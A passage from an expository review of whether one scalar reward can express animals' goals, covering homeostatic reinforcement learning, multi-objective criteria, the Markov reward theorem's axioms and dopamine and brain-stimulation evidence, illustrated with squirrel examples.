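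Learned values can cover longer delays. In another experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, researchers gave rats a distinctive cue and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, every day for eight days. The drop in temperature faded over that time. On the ninth day the researchers gave only the cue, and the rats' temperature rose above normal, so the rats had learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin reproduced this with a simulated animal that valued each response by the discounted reduction in drive over the following 24 hours. Yoshida and colleagues give fever as a similar case, since a higher temperature now helps clear an infection and reduces total deviation later.

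So one reward can handle needs that are urgent or slow. It has more trouble with needs that an animal *discounts* at different rates. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows this with an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, and the agent discounts future play steeply, with γ = 0.5. A day of work is worth 0.3, discounted with γ = 0.9. If the agent adds the two values together, its plans are worth:

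| Plan | Total value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same table and puts work off again, so it always plays, which is the worst of the four plans. Pitis proves that objectives with different discount rates cannot, in general, be merged into one consistent reward that depends only on the current state and action, although objectives with equal rates can be.

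He solves this by adding one number per objective to the state, which tracks how far that objective's weight has shrunk. After the first day the weight of play is 0.5 and the weight of work is 0.9. Always working is now worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70. Playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68. The agent therefore goes to work as planned, and it still receives a single reward at each step.

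This result gives some support to Vamplew and colleagues' objection, but only if animals discount relief from pain and relief from hunger at different rates. Pain can be more urgent than hunger without the rates being different. In the thorn example, the difference in urgency came entirely from the size of the deviations, so both needs could have had the same γ.

### What the answer assumes

The replies on exchange rates and time scales both depend on a fixed drive function. Keramati and Gutkin treat the setpoint as constant and suggest that a setpoint that shifts with experience might help explain drug addiction and obesity. Yoshida and colleagues note that the theory can be extended to moving setpoints. The reward would still be one number at each step, but the learner would have to know the current setpoint. Otherwise, the same meal in the same bodily state would bring different rewards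 for no apparent reason.

The learner must also have access to the state of the body. Suppose the squirrel is hungrier on half of all days and thirstier on the other half, with the deficits from the first two rows of the table, but its learning system cannot tell which kind of day it is. Food and water then both earn about 0.64 on average, so the squirrel has no reason to prefer either and will often eat when it should drink. It fails because it lacks information, though the reward is the same scalar as before. Keramati and Gutkin assume that the learner observes the internal state perfectly, which no real animal does. But an animal's learning system does receive some information about the body. They note that dopamine neurons have receptors for ghrelin, a hormone that signals hunger, and for leptin and insulin, which reflect the body's stores of fat and sugar.

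Juechems and Summerfield doubt that this approach extends to everything people value. Silver and colleagues treat hunger as part of the agent's environment, which is reasonable, but it is harder to treat moods and moral attitudes that way. These also affect value, since a hamburger is worth less to someone who is nervous before an exam or to a committed vegetarian. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people form setpoints for goals such as financial stability and moral worth, and they describe reward as having many dimensions. However, their model chooses actions by how much each one reduces a single overall distance from these setpoints, so it is closer to scalar reward than their description suggests.

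Keramati and Gutkin limit their theory to rewards that have a regulatory system in the body, and leave social rewards and novelty as a challenge. Yoshida and colleagues are more optimistic about social contact, because recent work in mice found circuits in the hypothalamus, a regulatory centre at the base of the brain, that seem to control the need for company much as other circuits control hunger. There is no comparable evidence for moral aims such as equality and loyalty, which are also on Vamplew and colleagues' list.

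### What a single signal would and would not establish

Vamplew and colleagues are right that the discovery of one reward signal would not prove the reward-is-enough hypothesis, but there is a better reason than the one they give. The hypothesis is about why animals have the abilities they do. A single signal in a squirrel's brain would show that the squirrel had a scalar reward to maximise, but researchers would still have to show that its abilities exist because they help to increase that reward. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animals, for example, have a single reward, but they choose between only two or three actions, such as pecking one of two keys or doing nothing, and have no use for language or social skill.

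A single reward signal that serves many needs also doesn't count against the hypothesis, because a reward computed from hunger, thirst and injury can still be one number. For the variety of an animal's objectives to be evidence against scalar reward, Vamplew and colleagues would need to show that no single number can combine those objectives, or that the brain learns about its different rewards separately.

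## Which combinations of objectives cannot be expressed as one reward?

Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley recall in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* that after a 2015 talk on multi-objective learning, Sutton told the speakers that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". Whether he was right depends on how the objectives combine. A fixed weighted sum of rewards is itself a reward, and so is the reduction of a drive that depends on several needs. But some combinations can be expressed as a single reward only if the agent keeps track of more than its current situation, and others cannot be expressed as one at all.

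### Three places to spend a day

Suppose a squirrel can spend the day in one of three places, each with a fixed supply of food and water:

| Place | Food | Water | Sum with equal weights | Smaller amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oaks | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Stream | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Garden | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

Let w be the weight on food and v the weight on water. The oaks score 10w, the stream scores 10v, and the garden scores 4w + 4v. The better of the oaks and the stream scores at least the average of the two, which is 5w + 5v. So no positive weights make the garden the best choice.

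A squirrel that needs both food and water might still prefer the garden. If it judges each place by the smaller of the two amounts, the garden scores 4 and the other places score 0. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) describe a similar case in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*. A mine owner prefers a site with some of each of two minerals, because it partly satisfies clients who want different things, but no pair of mineral prices makes that site the most profitable.

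A designer could get the squirrel into the garden by giving it a reward of 1 for going there. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that every fixed rule of behaviour that involves no chance and depends only on the current state is optimal under some reward. But a reward for entering the garden specifies the behaviour rather than the goal, so the squirrel would keep going there after the garden had dried up. Silver and colleagues also say they mean something stronger than this.

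It is better to reward the smaller amount directly, but the timing matters. If the squirrel were rewarded this way at every mouthful, the reward would always be zero, because no mouthful contains both food and water. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) describes this step-by-step method as suitable for combinations that matter at a single moment, for example because they are dangerous. For the day's totals, the squirrel should receive nothing until evening and then a reward equal to the smaller of its total food and total water. That reward is one number, and it makes the garden the best of the three places.

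The squirrel also has to know its totals so far. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, an agent reaches the same state with one of two histories and then has the same two options. In the squirrel's terms, it must choose in the afternoon between a place that yields (4, 4) and one that yields (0, 5):

| Food and water by noon | Afternoon choice | Day's total | Reward in the evening |
|---|---|---|---|
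| (5, 0) | (4, 4) | (9, 4) | 4 |
| (5, 0) | (0, 5) | (5, 5) | 5 |
| (3, 3) | (4, 4) | (7, 7) | 7 |
| (3, 3) | (0, 5) | (3, 8) | 3 |

The right choice depends on what happened in the morning. A reward is *Markov* if it depends only on the current state and action. The evening reward is Markov only if the state includes the running totals. With the totals included, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a scalar reward.

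Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley object that an agent learns slowly when its only reward comes at the end, although they accept that this doesn't contradict the reward-is-enough hypothesis, which makes no claim about speed. Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AETDICE*, avoid the delay by spreading the same reward over the day. At each step the agent receives the amount by which that step raises its final score:

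reward = u(totals after the step) − u(totals before it)

Here u is the function that turns the totals into a score, in this case by taking the smaller one. A squirrel with totals of (5, 0) that drinks 5 units of water gets a reward of 5 immediately. Over the day, these rewards add up to the evening reward. Drive reduction also rewards the change in a score that depends on several quantities.

### When only the average matters

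Now suppose the squirrel tosses a coin every morning and goes to the oaks on heads and the stream on tails. On any one day it has either no food or no water. Over many days it averages 5 of each, more of both than the garden provides. Whether tossing the coin is better than going to the garden depends on whether the squirrel's score is the average of each day's smaller amount, which is 0 for the coin, or the smaller of the two averages, which is 5.

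If G is the list of totals from one episode and E means the average over everything that might happen, the two criteria are:

- expected scalarised return (ESR) = E[u(G)], the average of the scores;
- scalarised expected return (SER) = u(E[G]), the score of the averages.

| Policy | ESR | SER |
|---|---|---|
| Always oaks | 0 | 0 |
| Always stream | 0 | 0 |
| Always garden | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss between oaks and stream | 0 | 5 |

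*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) explains that the two criteria lead to the same policies when u is a weighted sum, but can lead to very different ones when it is not. Kim and colleagues show this with the product of two totals instead of the smaller one. In their example, a weighted sum selects one of two extreme actions, ESR selects a compromise, and SER selects an equal mixture of the extremes. Roijers and colleagues recommend SER when someone will use a policy many times and the results accumulate, and ESR when the result of each episode matters separately, as for a patient who will undergo a treatment only once.

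No scalar reward can rank the coin above both the oaks and the stream, as this squirrel does. Take any reward for a day's behaviour, and let J be the average return that a policy earns from it. Since the coin sends the squirrel to each place half the time,

J(coin) = ½ J(oaks) + ½ J(stream)

The coin toss's return is the average of the returns from the two places, so it cannot be higher than both. If the coin toss is at least as good as each place on its own, all three returns must be equal. Any reward that makes the coin toss optimal therefore also makes it optimal to go to the oaks every day, and a squirrel that did that would die of thirst. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley accordingly say that an agent whose objectives are already combined into one reward can pursue ESR but not SER.

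Remembering totals from one day to the next helps, because the squirrel's whole life then counts as one episode. A reward for raising the smaller of its lifetime totals would lead it to alternate between the oaks and the stream without flipping a coin. Remembering only the current day's totals doesn't help, because the argument holds whatever the day's reward depends on.

The only goals that a single reward cannot express are those about averages over chance, rather than over time. For example, a squirrel could toss a coin at birth to decide whether to spend its whole life at the oaks, where there is food, or at the stream, where there is water. Its expected totals of food and water are balanced, so it does well by the SER criterion, but it is certain to lack one or the other. No scalar reward can rank the coin toss above both a whole life at the oaks and a whole life at the stream. But it's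 hard to see why an animal would rank the toss above both, since the toss only decides which of those two lives it gets.

### Five conditions on preferences

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which preferences a reward can express. They start from *histories*, sequences of steps in which an agent observes something and acts. A, B and C stand for gambles over histories. A ≿ B means A is at least as good as B, and A ~ B means they are equally good. The gamble pA + (1 − p)B gives A with probability p and B otherwise, and t·A is the step t followed by A. The discount γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and may differ from step to step.

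| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A ≿ B or B ≿ A | The agent can compare any two gambles. |
| Transitivity | If A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C | Preferences do not go round in circles. |
| Independence | A ≿ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C, for 0 < p < 1 | Adding the same chance of C to both sides does not change which is better. |
| Continuity | If A ≿ B ≿ C, some p from 0 to 1 gives pA + (1 − p)C ~ B | Some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in between. |
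| Temporal γ-indifference | [1/(1 + γ(t))] t·A + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] B ~ [1/(1 + γ(t))] t·B + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] A | Putting the same step before A and B multiplies the gap between them by γ(t). |

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used the first four to prove a famous theorem of decision theory. An agent that satisfies them acts as if it gave each outcome a number, its utility u, and preferred the gamble with the highest average utility. Bowling and colleagues added the fifth, and with it they proved the *Markov reward theorem*. Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a reward r(t) for each step, together with the discount γ(t), such that

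u(empty history) = 0

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

and A ≿ B exactly when the average of u under A is at least as high as under B. The second line is the rule for adding up discounted rewards.

One direction of the proof is short. The first four axioms imply that u exists. If A is a history h and B is the empty history in the fifth axiom, multiplying through by 1 + γ(t) gives u(t·h) = u(t) + γ(t) u(h), where u(t) is the reward for the step.

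The squirrel's two goals violate different axioms. If it cares about the smaller of its two amounts on each day, it satisfies the first four axioms, because it is maximising the average of a score. It violates the fifth, which lets an earlier step shrink the gap between two continuations but not reverse it. For a squirrel that has had nothing yet, (4, 4) is better than (0, 5) by 4. After a morning that yielded (5, 0), (0, 5) is better by 1, because it brings the day's total to (5, 5) instead of (9, 4).

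An objective with this violation can still be expressed as one reward if the reward can depend on the entire history. Bowling and colleagues show that the first four axioms alone guarantee such a reward, which equals the change in utility at each step. An agent with limited memory might be unable to compute it.

If the squirrel cares about the smaller of its two averages, it violates independence. It prefers the garden, which scores 4, to the oaks, which score 0. But an equal chance of the oaks or the stream averages (5, 5), which scores 5, while an equal chance of the garden or the stream averages (2, 7), which scores 2. No reward can reproduce this reversal of preference, even one that depends on the whole history.

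Skalse and Abate proved a similar limit for goals that rank policies by their expected return on each objective. A scalar Markov reward on the same states can reproduce such a ranking only if the goal amounts to a weighted sum of those returns. They also studied risk aversion, such as preferring a guaranteed 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. The standard formulas for risk aversion apply a concave function to the total return, and they showed that no Markov reward can do the same, at least when γ is 0.5 or more. Silver and colleagues say a scalar reward can represent risk-averse utilities (quoted in Vamplew and colleagues), but in general this is true only if the state includes the return so far.

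### Strict priorities, incomparable goods and limits on risk

A squirrel with *strict priorities* for safety over food would consider food only when two options were equally safe. Let A be a safe day with a nut, B a safe day without one, and C a day on which a hawk catches the squirrel. Continuity requires some mixture of A and C to be as good as B. But any mixture with even a tiny chance of C is worse than B, and a mixture with no chance of C is just A, which is better than B, so continuity fails. Bowling and colleagues note that Melvin Hausner dropped the continuity axiom in 1953 and obtained utilities with several dimensions, much like a vector reward.

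A scalar reward can approximate a strict priority. If being caught takes away as much reward as a million nuts give, the squirrel will go after one nut only when doing so raises its chance of being caught by less than one in a million.

Completeness fails when there are *incomparable goods*. Abel and colleagues give the example of a walk on the beach and eating breakfast, which may have no common measure. This differs from indifference, in which someone has compared the two and found them equal. If a good cup of coffee is added to the breakfast, a person who was indifferent should now choose the breakfast, but a person who can't compare the two may be just as undecided as before. A reward function gives every outcome a number, so it treats all outcomes as comparable.

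*Limits on expected risk* come from a type of problem called a constrained Markov decision process, in which an agent maximises one quantity while keeping the average of another within a limit. Suppose a squirrel wants as many nuts as possible but will not accept more than a 10% chance of meeting a hawk:

| Option | Nuts | Chance of meeting a hawk | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 4 | 10% | Yes |
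| Meadow | 10 | 20% | No |
| Nest | 0 | 0% | Yes |
| Half hedge, half nest | 2 | 5% | Yes |
| Half meadow, half nest | 5 | 10% | Yes |

The squirrel prefers the hedge to the meadow because the meadow is over the limit. When each is mixed with an equal chance of staying in the nest, both mixtures are within the limit, and the squirrel prefers the one with the meadow because it provides more nuts. This reversal violates independence. The preferences also violate continuity, because the squirrel prefers the hedge to the nest and the nest to the meadow, but any mixture of hedge and meadow is over the limit and therefore worse than the nest.

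The squirrel's best policy is to toss a coin between the meadow and the nest, so the earlier argument applies. A designer could replace the limit with a penalty for meeting a hawk. If the penalty is 50 nuts, the meadow scores 10 − 0.2 × 50 = 0, the same as the nest, and the hedge scores −1. The coin toss is then optimal, but so is going to the meadow every day. At a penalty of 49 the squirrel always goes to the meadow, and at 51 it always stays in the nest.

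Bowling and colleagues think such goals have a deeper problem. Once the coin has landed and the squirrel is due to go to the meadow, it faces a 20% risk, which is over its limit, so it should refuse to go. Under the same goal, the squirrel should accept the plan in the morning and reject it a minute later, although it has learned nothing new about the meadow. They argue that people may find independence too strict, but that it's much harder to defend a goal under which the right choice changes merely because one of the possible outcomes has happened.

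### What several rewards can do that one cannot

A vector of several reward signals may be able to express a goal that a single reward cannot. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) studied goals that divide policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A vector reward expresses such a goal if every acceptable policy reaches the minimum return set for each component and every unacceptable policy misses at least one minimum.

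In one example, a squirrel goes back and forth between two trees and either leaves a nut or does not at each visit. The acceptable policies are to leave nuts only at the first tree or only at the second. Leaving them at both or at neither is unacceptable.

Let x be the extra reward for leaving a nut at the first tree and y the extra reward for leaving one at the second. For "first tree only" to be optimal, x cannot be negative and y cannot be positive. For "second tree only" to be optimal, x cannot be positive and y cannot be negative. If both policies are optimal, x and y must therefore be zero, which makes all four policies equally good.

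Miura's solution uses two rewards. Each nut the squirrel leaves counts as +1 on the first and −1 on the second. The first return must be at least 2 and the second at least −8, so the discounted number of nuts left must be between 2 and 8. With γ = 0.9, leaving nuts at both trees gives 10 and leaving none gives 0, while the acceptable policies give about 5.3 and 4.7. Miura proved that such a solution always exists for deterministic policies if the acceptable ones lead to different behaviour from the unacceptable ones.

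The two-tree problem comes from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), which Doina Precup and Satinder Singh, two of the researchers behind the reward-is-enough hypothesis, co-wrote. The paper attributes such failures to the restriction to Markov rewards. If the squirrel remembers what it did at the last tree, a single reward is enough, because it can get a reward of 1 whenever it does the opposite at the next tree. Miura's result therefore shows that several rewards can do more than a single reward when memory is equal, but not that they can do more than a single reward with better memory.

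### Do real animals have such goals?

In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Mani Hamidi and Terrence Deacon argue that bodily needs cannot be expressed as one reward because of the form each need takes, not because there are several of them. An animal dies if its temperature or blood concentration goes too far in either direction, so they think a bodily need works less like a quantity to maximise than like a minimum standard to meet. They compare gathering food within a survival budget to a constrained decision process, and conclude that no scalar reward can represent it.

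Their conclusion holds only if the limit applies to an expected value, but the body's limits apply to what actually happens. A squirrel dies when its actual temperature gets too high, not when the average over its possible temperatures does. A scalar reward can express a limit on what actually happens. If crossing the limit kills the squirrel, all later reward stops, and a designer can add a penalty if losing that reward isn't enough of a deterrent. A goal with this kind of limit gives each history a score, so it satisfies the first four axioms.

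The remaining axiom, temporal γ-indifference, requires a state that includes whatever the reward depends on. An animal's body provides much of that state. A squirrel doesn't have to remember everything it ate and drank, because its blood sugar and hydration reflect the difference between what it has taken in and what it has used.

An animal that weighs risk against food could also look as if it had a limit on expected risk. While the squirrel stays in its nest, it gets hungrier and food becomes more rewarding, until the meadow is worth the danger. After a meal, the danger outweighs the food again and the squirrel stays home. It might spend half its days in the meadow without choosing at random or observing any limit. To establish that an animal has a limit, researchers would need to show that mixing in a safe option reverses its preference, and that changes in its hunger or knowledge don't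 explain the reversal.

Strict priorities are even less likely in animals. A squirrel that put safety strictly first would never leave its nest for a nut if doing so added any risk. Squirrels do go out, so they must trade some safety for food.

Hamidi and Deacon also argue that evolution's goal, the persistence of living things, is not complete, meaning that it does not rank all outcomes. Their reason is that evolution produces organisms suited to different ways of life, such as grass and grasshoppers, and nothing determines which of them is better. Hamidi and Deacon may be right about evolution, but Bowling and colleagues apply completeness to the preferences of one agent, and a grasshopper can have a complete ranking of its own options even if no one can rank it against grass.

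Humans are more likely to have objectives that one reward cannot express. Justice and mercy may be incomparable, and people often violate independence when they choose between gambles. Abel and colleagues mention the best-known case, the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from each, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain $1 million to prefer the 11% chance of $1 million too.

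Bowling and colleagues reply that what people do is not the same as what they are trying to achieve. Someone whose choices show the Allais paradox may have a consistent goal and pursue it badly. The reply is fair, but it makes the reward hypothesis hard to test, since any inconsistent choice could count as a mistake. Abel and colleagues want anyone who writes down a reward to recognise that it forces the goal to satisfy all five axioms, and to consider other ways of describing goals. They do not ask researchers to abandon the hypothesis.

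### An inexpressible goal is not an unreachable ability

A goal that violates any of the first four axioms counts against the reward hypothesis. But the reward-is-enough hypothesis is about abilities, and an animal may need the same abilities whether or not a reward can express its goal. A squirrel in the meadow has to spot hawks, judge distances and remember where the hedge is, whether it keeps its risk below a limit or weighs each risk against the food.

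Vamplew and colleagues agree that maximising a scalar reward could produce knowledge, learning and imitation, and is sufficient for the development and use of language. But they doubt that it explains the full complexity of human language. For example, a speaker may want to persuade someone now and still keep that person's trust, and they think the ability to do both is far more likely to come from several objectives than from one.

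But a return includes later rewards, so a speaker with a single reward would have reason to protect a listener's trust if losing it meant less reward in future. For the formal limits to count against the reward-is-enough hypothesis, someone would have to identify an ability that an agent could develop only by pursuing a goal that no scalar reward expresses. Neither the coin toss nor the limit on risk seems to require such an ability.

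## What is the evidence that the brain uses one common signal or scale of value?

Brains might not use a single reward, even though one could probably express most of an animal's goals. The best evidence that they use one comes from recordings of dopamine neurons, from rats that trade electrical stimulation of the brain for sugar, and from areas of the cortex where activity rises with the value of whatever is on offer.

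### The dopamine recordings

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, used temporal-difference learning to explain recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on to get a drop of fruit juice. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as the light came on, and the neurons fired at the light instead of the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing fell well below its usual rate when the juice was due, more than a second after the light, even though no external cue marked that moment.

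These errors match those of a squirrel that finds a nut for the first time, learns which branch marks the spot, and later discovers that a rival has stolen the nut. The timing also fits. When the juice came half a second early or late, the burst returned, and when it came late, firing also paused at the time the juice usually arrived.

The signal was similar across neurons and rewards. Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons responded in this way, and a morsel of apple produced the same kind of burst as a drop of juice. Schultz (2013), in *Updating dopamine reward signals*, reported that 75–80% respond to unexpected food or drink, with bursts that begin within a tenth of a second and last less than a fifth of a second. In 1997, Schultz and colleagues concluded that the neurons' output was "consistent with a scalar prediction error signal". In 2015, Schultz called dopamine a global reward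 signal and contrasted it with prediction errors from neurons in the striatum, amygdala and frontal cortex, which reach only selected groups of cells.

Schultz and colleagues also warned that one number might be enough only when an animal has few choices. An animal that could not tell which stimulus had changed the broadcast error might learn to approach food when it was thirsty. They thought that behaviour in realistic settings requires vector signals about the type of reward and the stimuli that predict it, and expected other parts of the brain to provide them. A learner with a scalar reward can also avoid approaching food when it is thirsty if it has information about the state of its body, so their view does not commit them to a vector reward.

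### Juice, food and risk on one scale

Similar bursts for apple and juice do not prove that the brain puts them on one scale, because the experimenters had not measured how much the monkeys valued each. Lak, Stauffer and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine prediction error responses integrate subjective value from different reward dimensions*, measured this first. They taught two monkeys which reward to expect after each of six pictures. The reward was black currant juice, a second juice, or an even chance of either. The amount was either always 0.45 ml or equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.6 ml.

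The monkeys chose between every pair of pictures. If a monkey usually chose A over B and B over C, it also chose A over C more than half the time, and this was true of all 20 sets of three pictures. The monkeys' choices therefore met the conditions of completeness and transitivity, in a form that allows for some randomness. The researchers then offered each picture against varying amounts of black currant juice to find the amount at which the monkey had no preference. This gave every picture a value in millilitres of juice.

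Finally, they showed the pictures one at a time while recording from 77 dopamine neurons. In about two thirds of these neurons, the response rose with the picture's value to the monkey. The neurons paused for the least valued pictures and fired in bursts for the most valued. Pictures that predicted different rewards of similar value produced indistinguishable responses. The responses also matched each monkey's preferences. One monkey cared about the type of juice but not about these gambles, and its neurons responded differently to different juices but not to different levels of risk. The other preferred one of the juices and also liked to gamble, and its neurons responded to both juice type and risk.

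Lak and colleagues repeated the test with the second monkey, using a mash of banana, chocolate and hazelnut. The monkey preferred the mash to small amounts of juice but preferred large amounts of juice to the mash. The responses of 15 of 20 neurons followed this ranking.

Two later experiments support the idea that dopamine responses reflect what a reward is worth to the animal. Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, used gambles to measure how two monkeys' utility rose with the amount of juice. The dopamine responses were larger where this utility curve was steeper. Hill, Hickman and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine neurons encode trial-by-trial subjective reward value in an auction-like task*, trained monkeys to bid for juice in an auction that penalised inaccurate bids. The monkeys' bids for the same amount of juice varied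 from trial to trial, and the dopamine responses varied with them.

Schultz co-wrote all three studies, and the evidence on different kinds of reward is limited. *Reward Bases* describes the experiment by Lak and colleagues as the only published one to record individual dopamine neurons while stimuli predicted different types of reward, and cautions that results from so few neurons in one monkey need confirmation. Black currant juice and banana mash both contain sugar, so comparing food with plain water would be a harder test. Lak and colleagues also did not vary the monkeys' hunger or thirst, so their results do not show how changes in those needs would affect the signal.

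### What a prediction error shows about reward

The burst disappears when a monkey expects its juice, so it cannot be the reward itself. But if an animal was not expecting a reward and expects no more after it, the error equals the reward. The burst after an unexpected drop of juice is therefore the closest these recordings come to measuring r.

A learner that computes one error needs one reward term. Food and juice can contribute to the same error only if they are on the same scale when the brain adds them, so the results from Lak and colleagues are indirect evidence for a scalar reward.

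They do not show where the adding happens, though. Suppose a squirrel expects a fruit worth 3 as food and 2 as water, and the fruit turns out to be worth 5 as food and nothing as water. Ignoring later rewards, the errors are:

| | Food | Water | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Received | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Error | +2 | −2 | 0 |

Suppose a fruit gives an animal more food and less water than it expected, and the two errors cancel. The animal's brain might combine food and water first and compute only the total error, or it might compute the two errors separately and then add them. A neuron that carried the total would not respond in either case, but only a brain that computed the separate errors could learn to expect more food and less water from the fruit. To tell the two kinds of brain apart, researchers would have to look for the separate errors.

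It is also unclear where the reward term comes from. Schultz and colleagues listed what a nervous system needs to compute and use the error: a measure of reward, a signal for how the prediction is changing, a place to add them, and a route by which the error reaches the areas that make predictions. They proposed that dopamine neurons, which receive input from many regions, do the adding. But Schultz pointed out in 2015 that the body has receptors for light and sugar and none for reward, so the brain has to work out how rewarding something is.

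Lak and colleagues name several possible sources of the dopamine signal. In rodents, dopamine neurons receive input from the amygdala, the orbitofrontal cortex (a region above the eyes) and the lateral hypothalamus. Neurons in the lateral hypothalamus respond to the subjective value of a reward and change their activity as an animal becomes full, so they could supply a reward signal that already takes need into account. Inhibitory neurons next to the dopamine neurons may signal the expected reward, which is subtracted from the actual reward to give the prediction error. Diederen and Fletcher (2020), in *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond*, add that dopamine neurons help to compute this error rather than just relaying it.

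These findings do not identify a single pathway that delivers r. Several regions may each supply part of r, which would then exist only as a sum inside the dopamine neurons. The reward would still be a scalar, and this would fit Sutton and Barto's description of r as a summary of many signals.

### From prediction errors to more reward

A single error signal would better support the reward-is-enough hypothesis if it also led animals to seek greater rewards. In *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, Schultz (2024) proposes how it could. He starts from the finding that monkeys and rodents repeat actions that excite their dopamine neurons, even when researchers stimulate the neurons with electricity or light and give no natural reward. Outside the laboratory, an animal has to find a reward better than it predicted to excite these neurons. Each such reward raises the prediction, so the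 next one has to be better still to have the same effect.

Suppose a squirrel corrects its prediction by half of each error:

| Nut | Predicted worth | Actual worth | Error | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 8 | +4 | 6 |
| Second | 6 | 8 | +2 | 7 |
| Third | 7 | 11 | +4 | 9 |
| Fourth | 9 | 3 | −6 | 6 |
| Fifth | 6 | 8 | +2 | 7 |

The second nut is as good as the first but produces half the error. A nut must be worth 11 to produce an error of 4 again. After the disappointing fourth nut, the prediction falls, so an ordinary nut is again a pleasant surprise. The cycle ends when the squirrel can't find anything better.

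However, an animal that seeks positive errors may not maximise its reward. A squirrel that alternated between a poor tree and a rich one would have more pleasant surprises than one that stayed at the rich tree, but it would eat less. Schultz considers a similar problem, in which small, uncertain rewards keep producing errors while a larger, reliable reward no longer does. He concedes that the small rewards might attract an animal for a while, but he expects it to prefer the larger reward overall because a cue for that reward excites dopamine neurons more strongly.

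He also argues that a system with a fixed setpoint, as in homeostatic reinforcement learning, could not drive this climb, because it corrects errors by returning to the same level. He seems to overstate the contrast. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, the setpoint applies to the animal's body, not its predictions. The predictions could still climb to the best reward available, which would be a meal that met the animal's needs rather than an ever larger one.

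Schultz concludes that dopamine is only one of at least two distinct mechanisms the brain has for maximising reward. Animals will also work for electrical stimulation of the cerebral cortex and the cerebellum. Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, striatum and amygdala encode the values of objects and actions, and stimulating some of these areas can influence choices.

### Trading brain stimulation for sugar

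Self-stimulation experiments predate the dopamine recordings. A rat with an electrode in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres running through the lateral hypothalamus, will press a lever frantically for bursts of current, even if this means missing its only meal of the day. Shizgal and Conover (1996), in *On the neural computation of utility*, suggested that such a crude signal can mean something to a rat because it acts at a stage where the brain has already reduced every reward to a single quantity.

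To test this, Shizgal and Conover had rats choose between brain stimulation and sugar water. A pump delivered the sugar water into the mouth, and it drained out through a tube in the stomach so the rats did not get full. One rat would work for trains of 34 or 38 electrical pulses when these were the only reward, but gave them up when it could have sugar water instead. At 43 pulses it liked the two equally. A rat that took any stimulation above some threshold would not have given up the weaker trains, so Shizgal and Conover concluded that the rat compared both rewards on one scale.

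The two rewards also added together. The researchers offered the rat a package of sugar and a 43-pulse train, and varied the strength of the stimulation it could choose instead. The rat gave up sugar alone for a train of 48 pulses, but gave up the package only when the train had 68. This doesn't show that the values add exactly, because pulses are not units of value. *Neural basis of utility estimation* (Shizgal, 1997) describes experiments in which the value of stimulation rose steeply with its frequency at first, then levelled off.

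Shizgal cites another reason to think the electrode produces a one-dimensional signal. Rats are indifferent between a strong current at a low frequency and a weaker current at a suitably higher one. The simplest explanation is that only the total number of impulses matters, regardless of which fibres carry them.

Bodily needs seem to affect a reward's value before that value reaches the common scale. When Shizgal and Conover used a diuretic to deplete rats of sodium, salt water became more valuable to them but stimulation did not. In another test, they closed the tube that drained the rats' stomachs so that sugar water built up. The rats swallowed about 30 ml in half an hour. By the end, one no longer preferred sugar plus stimulation to stimulation alone, and two others preferred stimulation alone. The value of the stimulation had hardly changed.

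Shizgal and Conover reasoned that a shortage of salt can raise the value of salt without raising the value of sugar only if the brain still distinguishes the two where the shortage has its effect. They therefore proposed that the brain first adjusts each reward for the relevant need and then converts them all into one quantity. Homeostatic reinforcement learning requires this order, which could allow one signal to serve many needs. However, Shizgal and Conover had not yet checked that sodium depletion leaves the value of sugar unchanged. Shizgal also acknowledges that severe food restriction makes rats respond to weaker stimulation, which is hard to explain if hunger has its effect before the stimulated stage.

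Researchers long assumed that the electrode worked by exciting dopamine neurons, which would have made dopamine the common scale. Trujillo-Pisanty, Conover and colleagues (2020) cast doubt on this in *Dopamine neurons do not constitute an obligatory stage*. They had rats work for light that activated their dopamine neurons directly, and gave them a drug that slows the removal of dopamine. As *Introducing the PLOS ONE Collection on the neuroscience of reward* explains, the drug changed how the rats responded to both the strength of this stimulation and the work required to get it. With an electrode in the medial forebrain bundle, the same drug changes only the response to the work required. If the electrical signal had to pass through dopamine neurons, the drug should have had the same effects in both cases.

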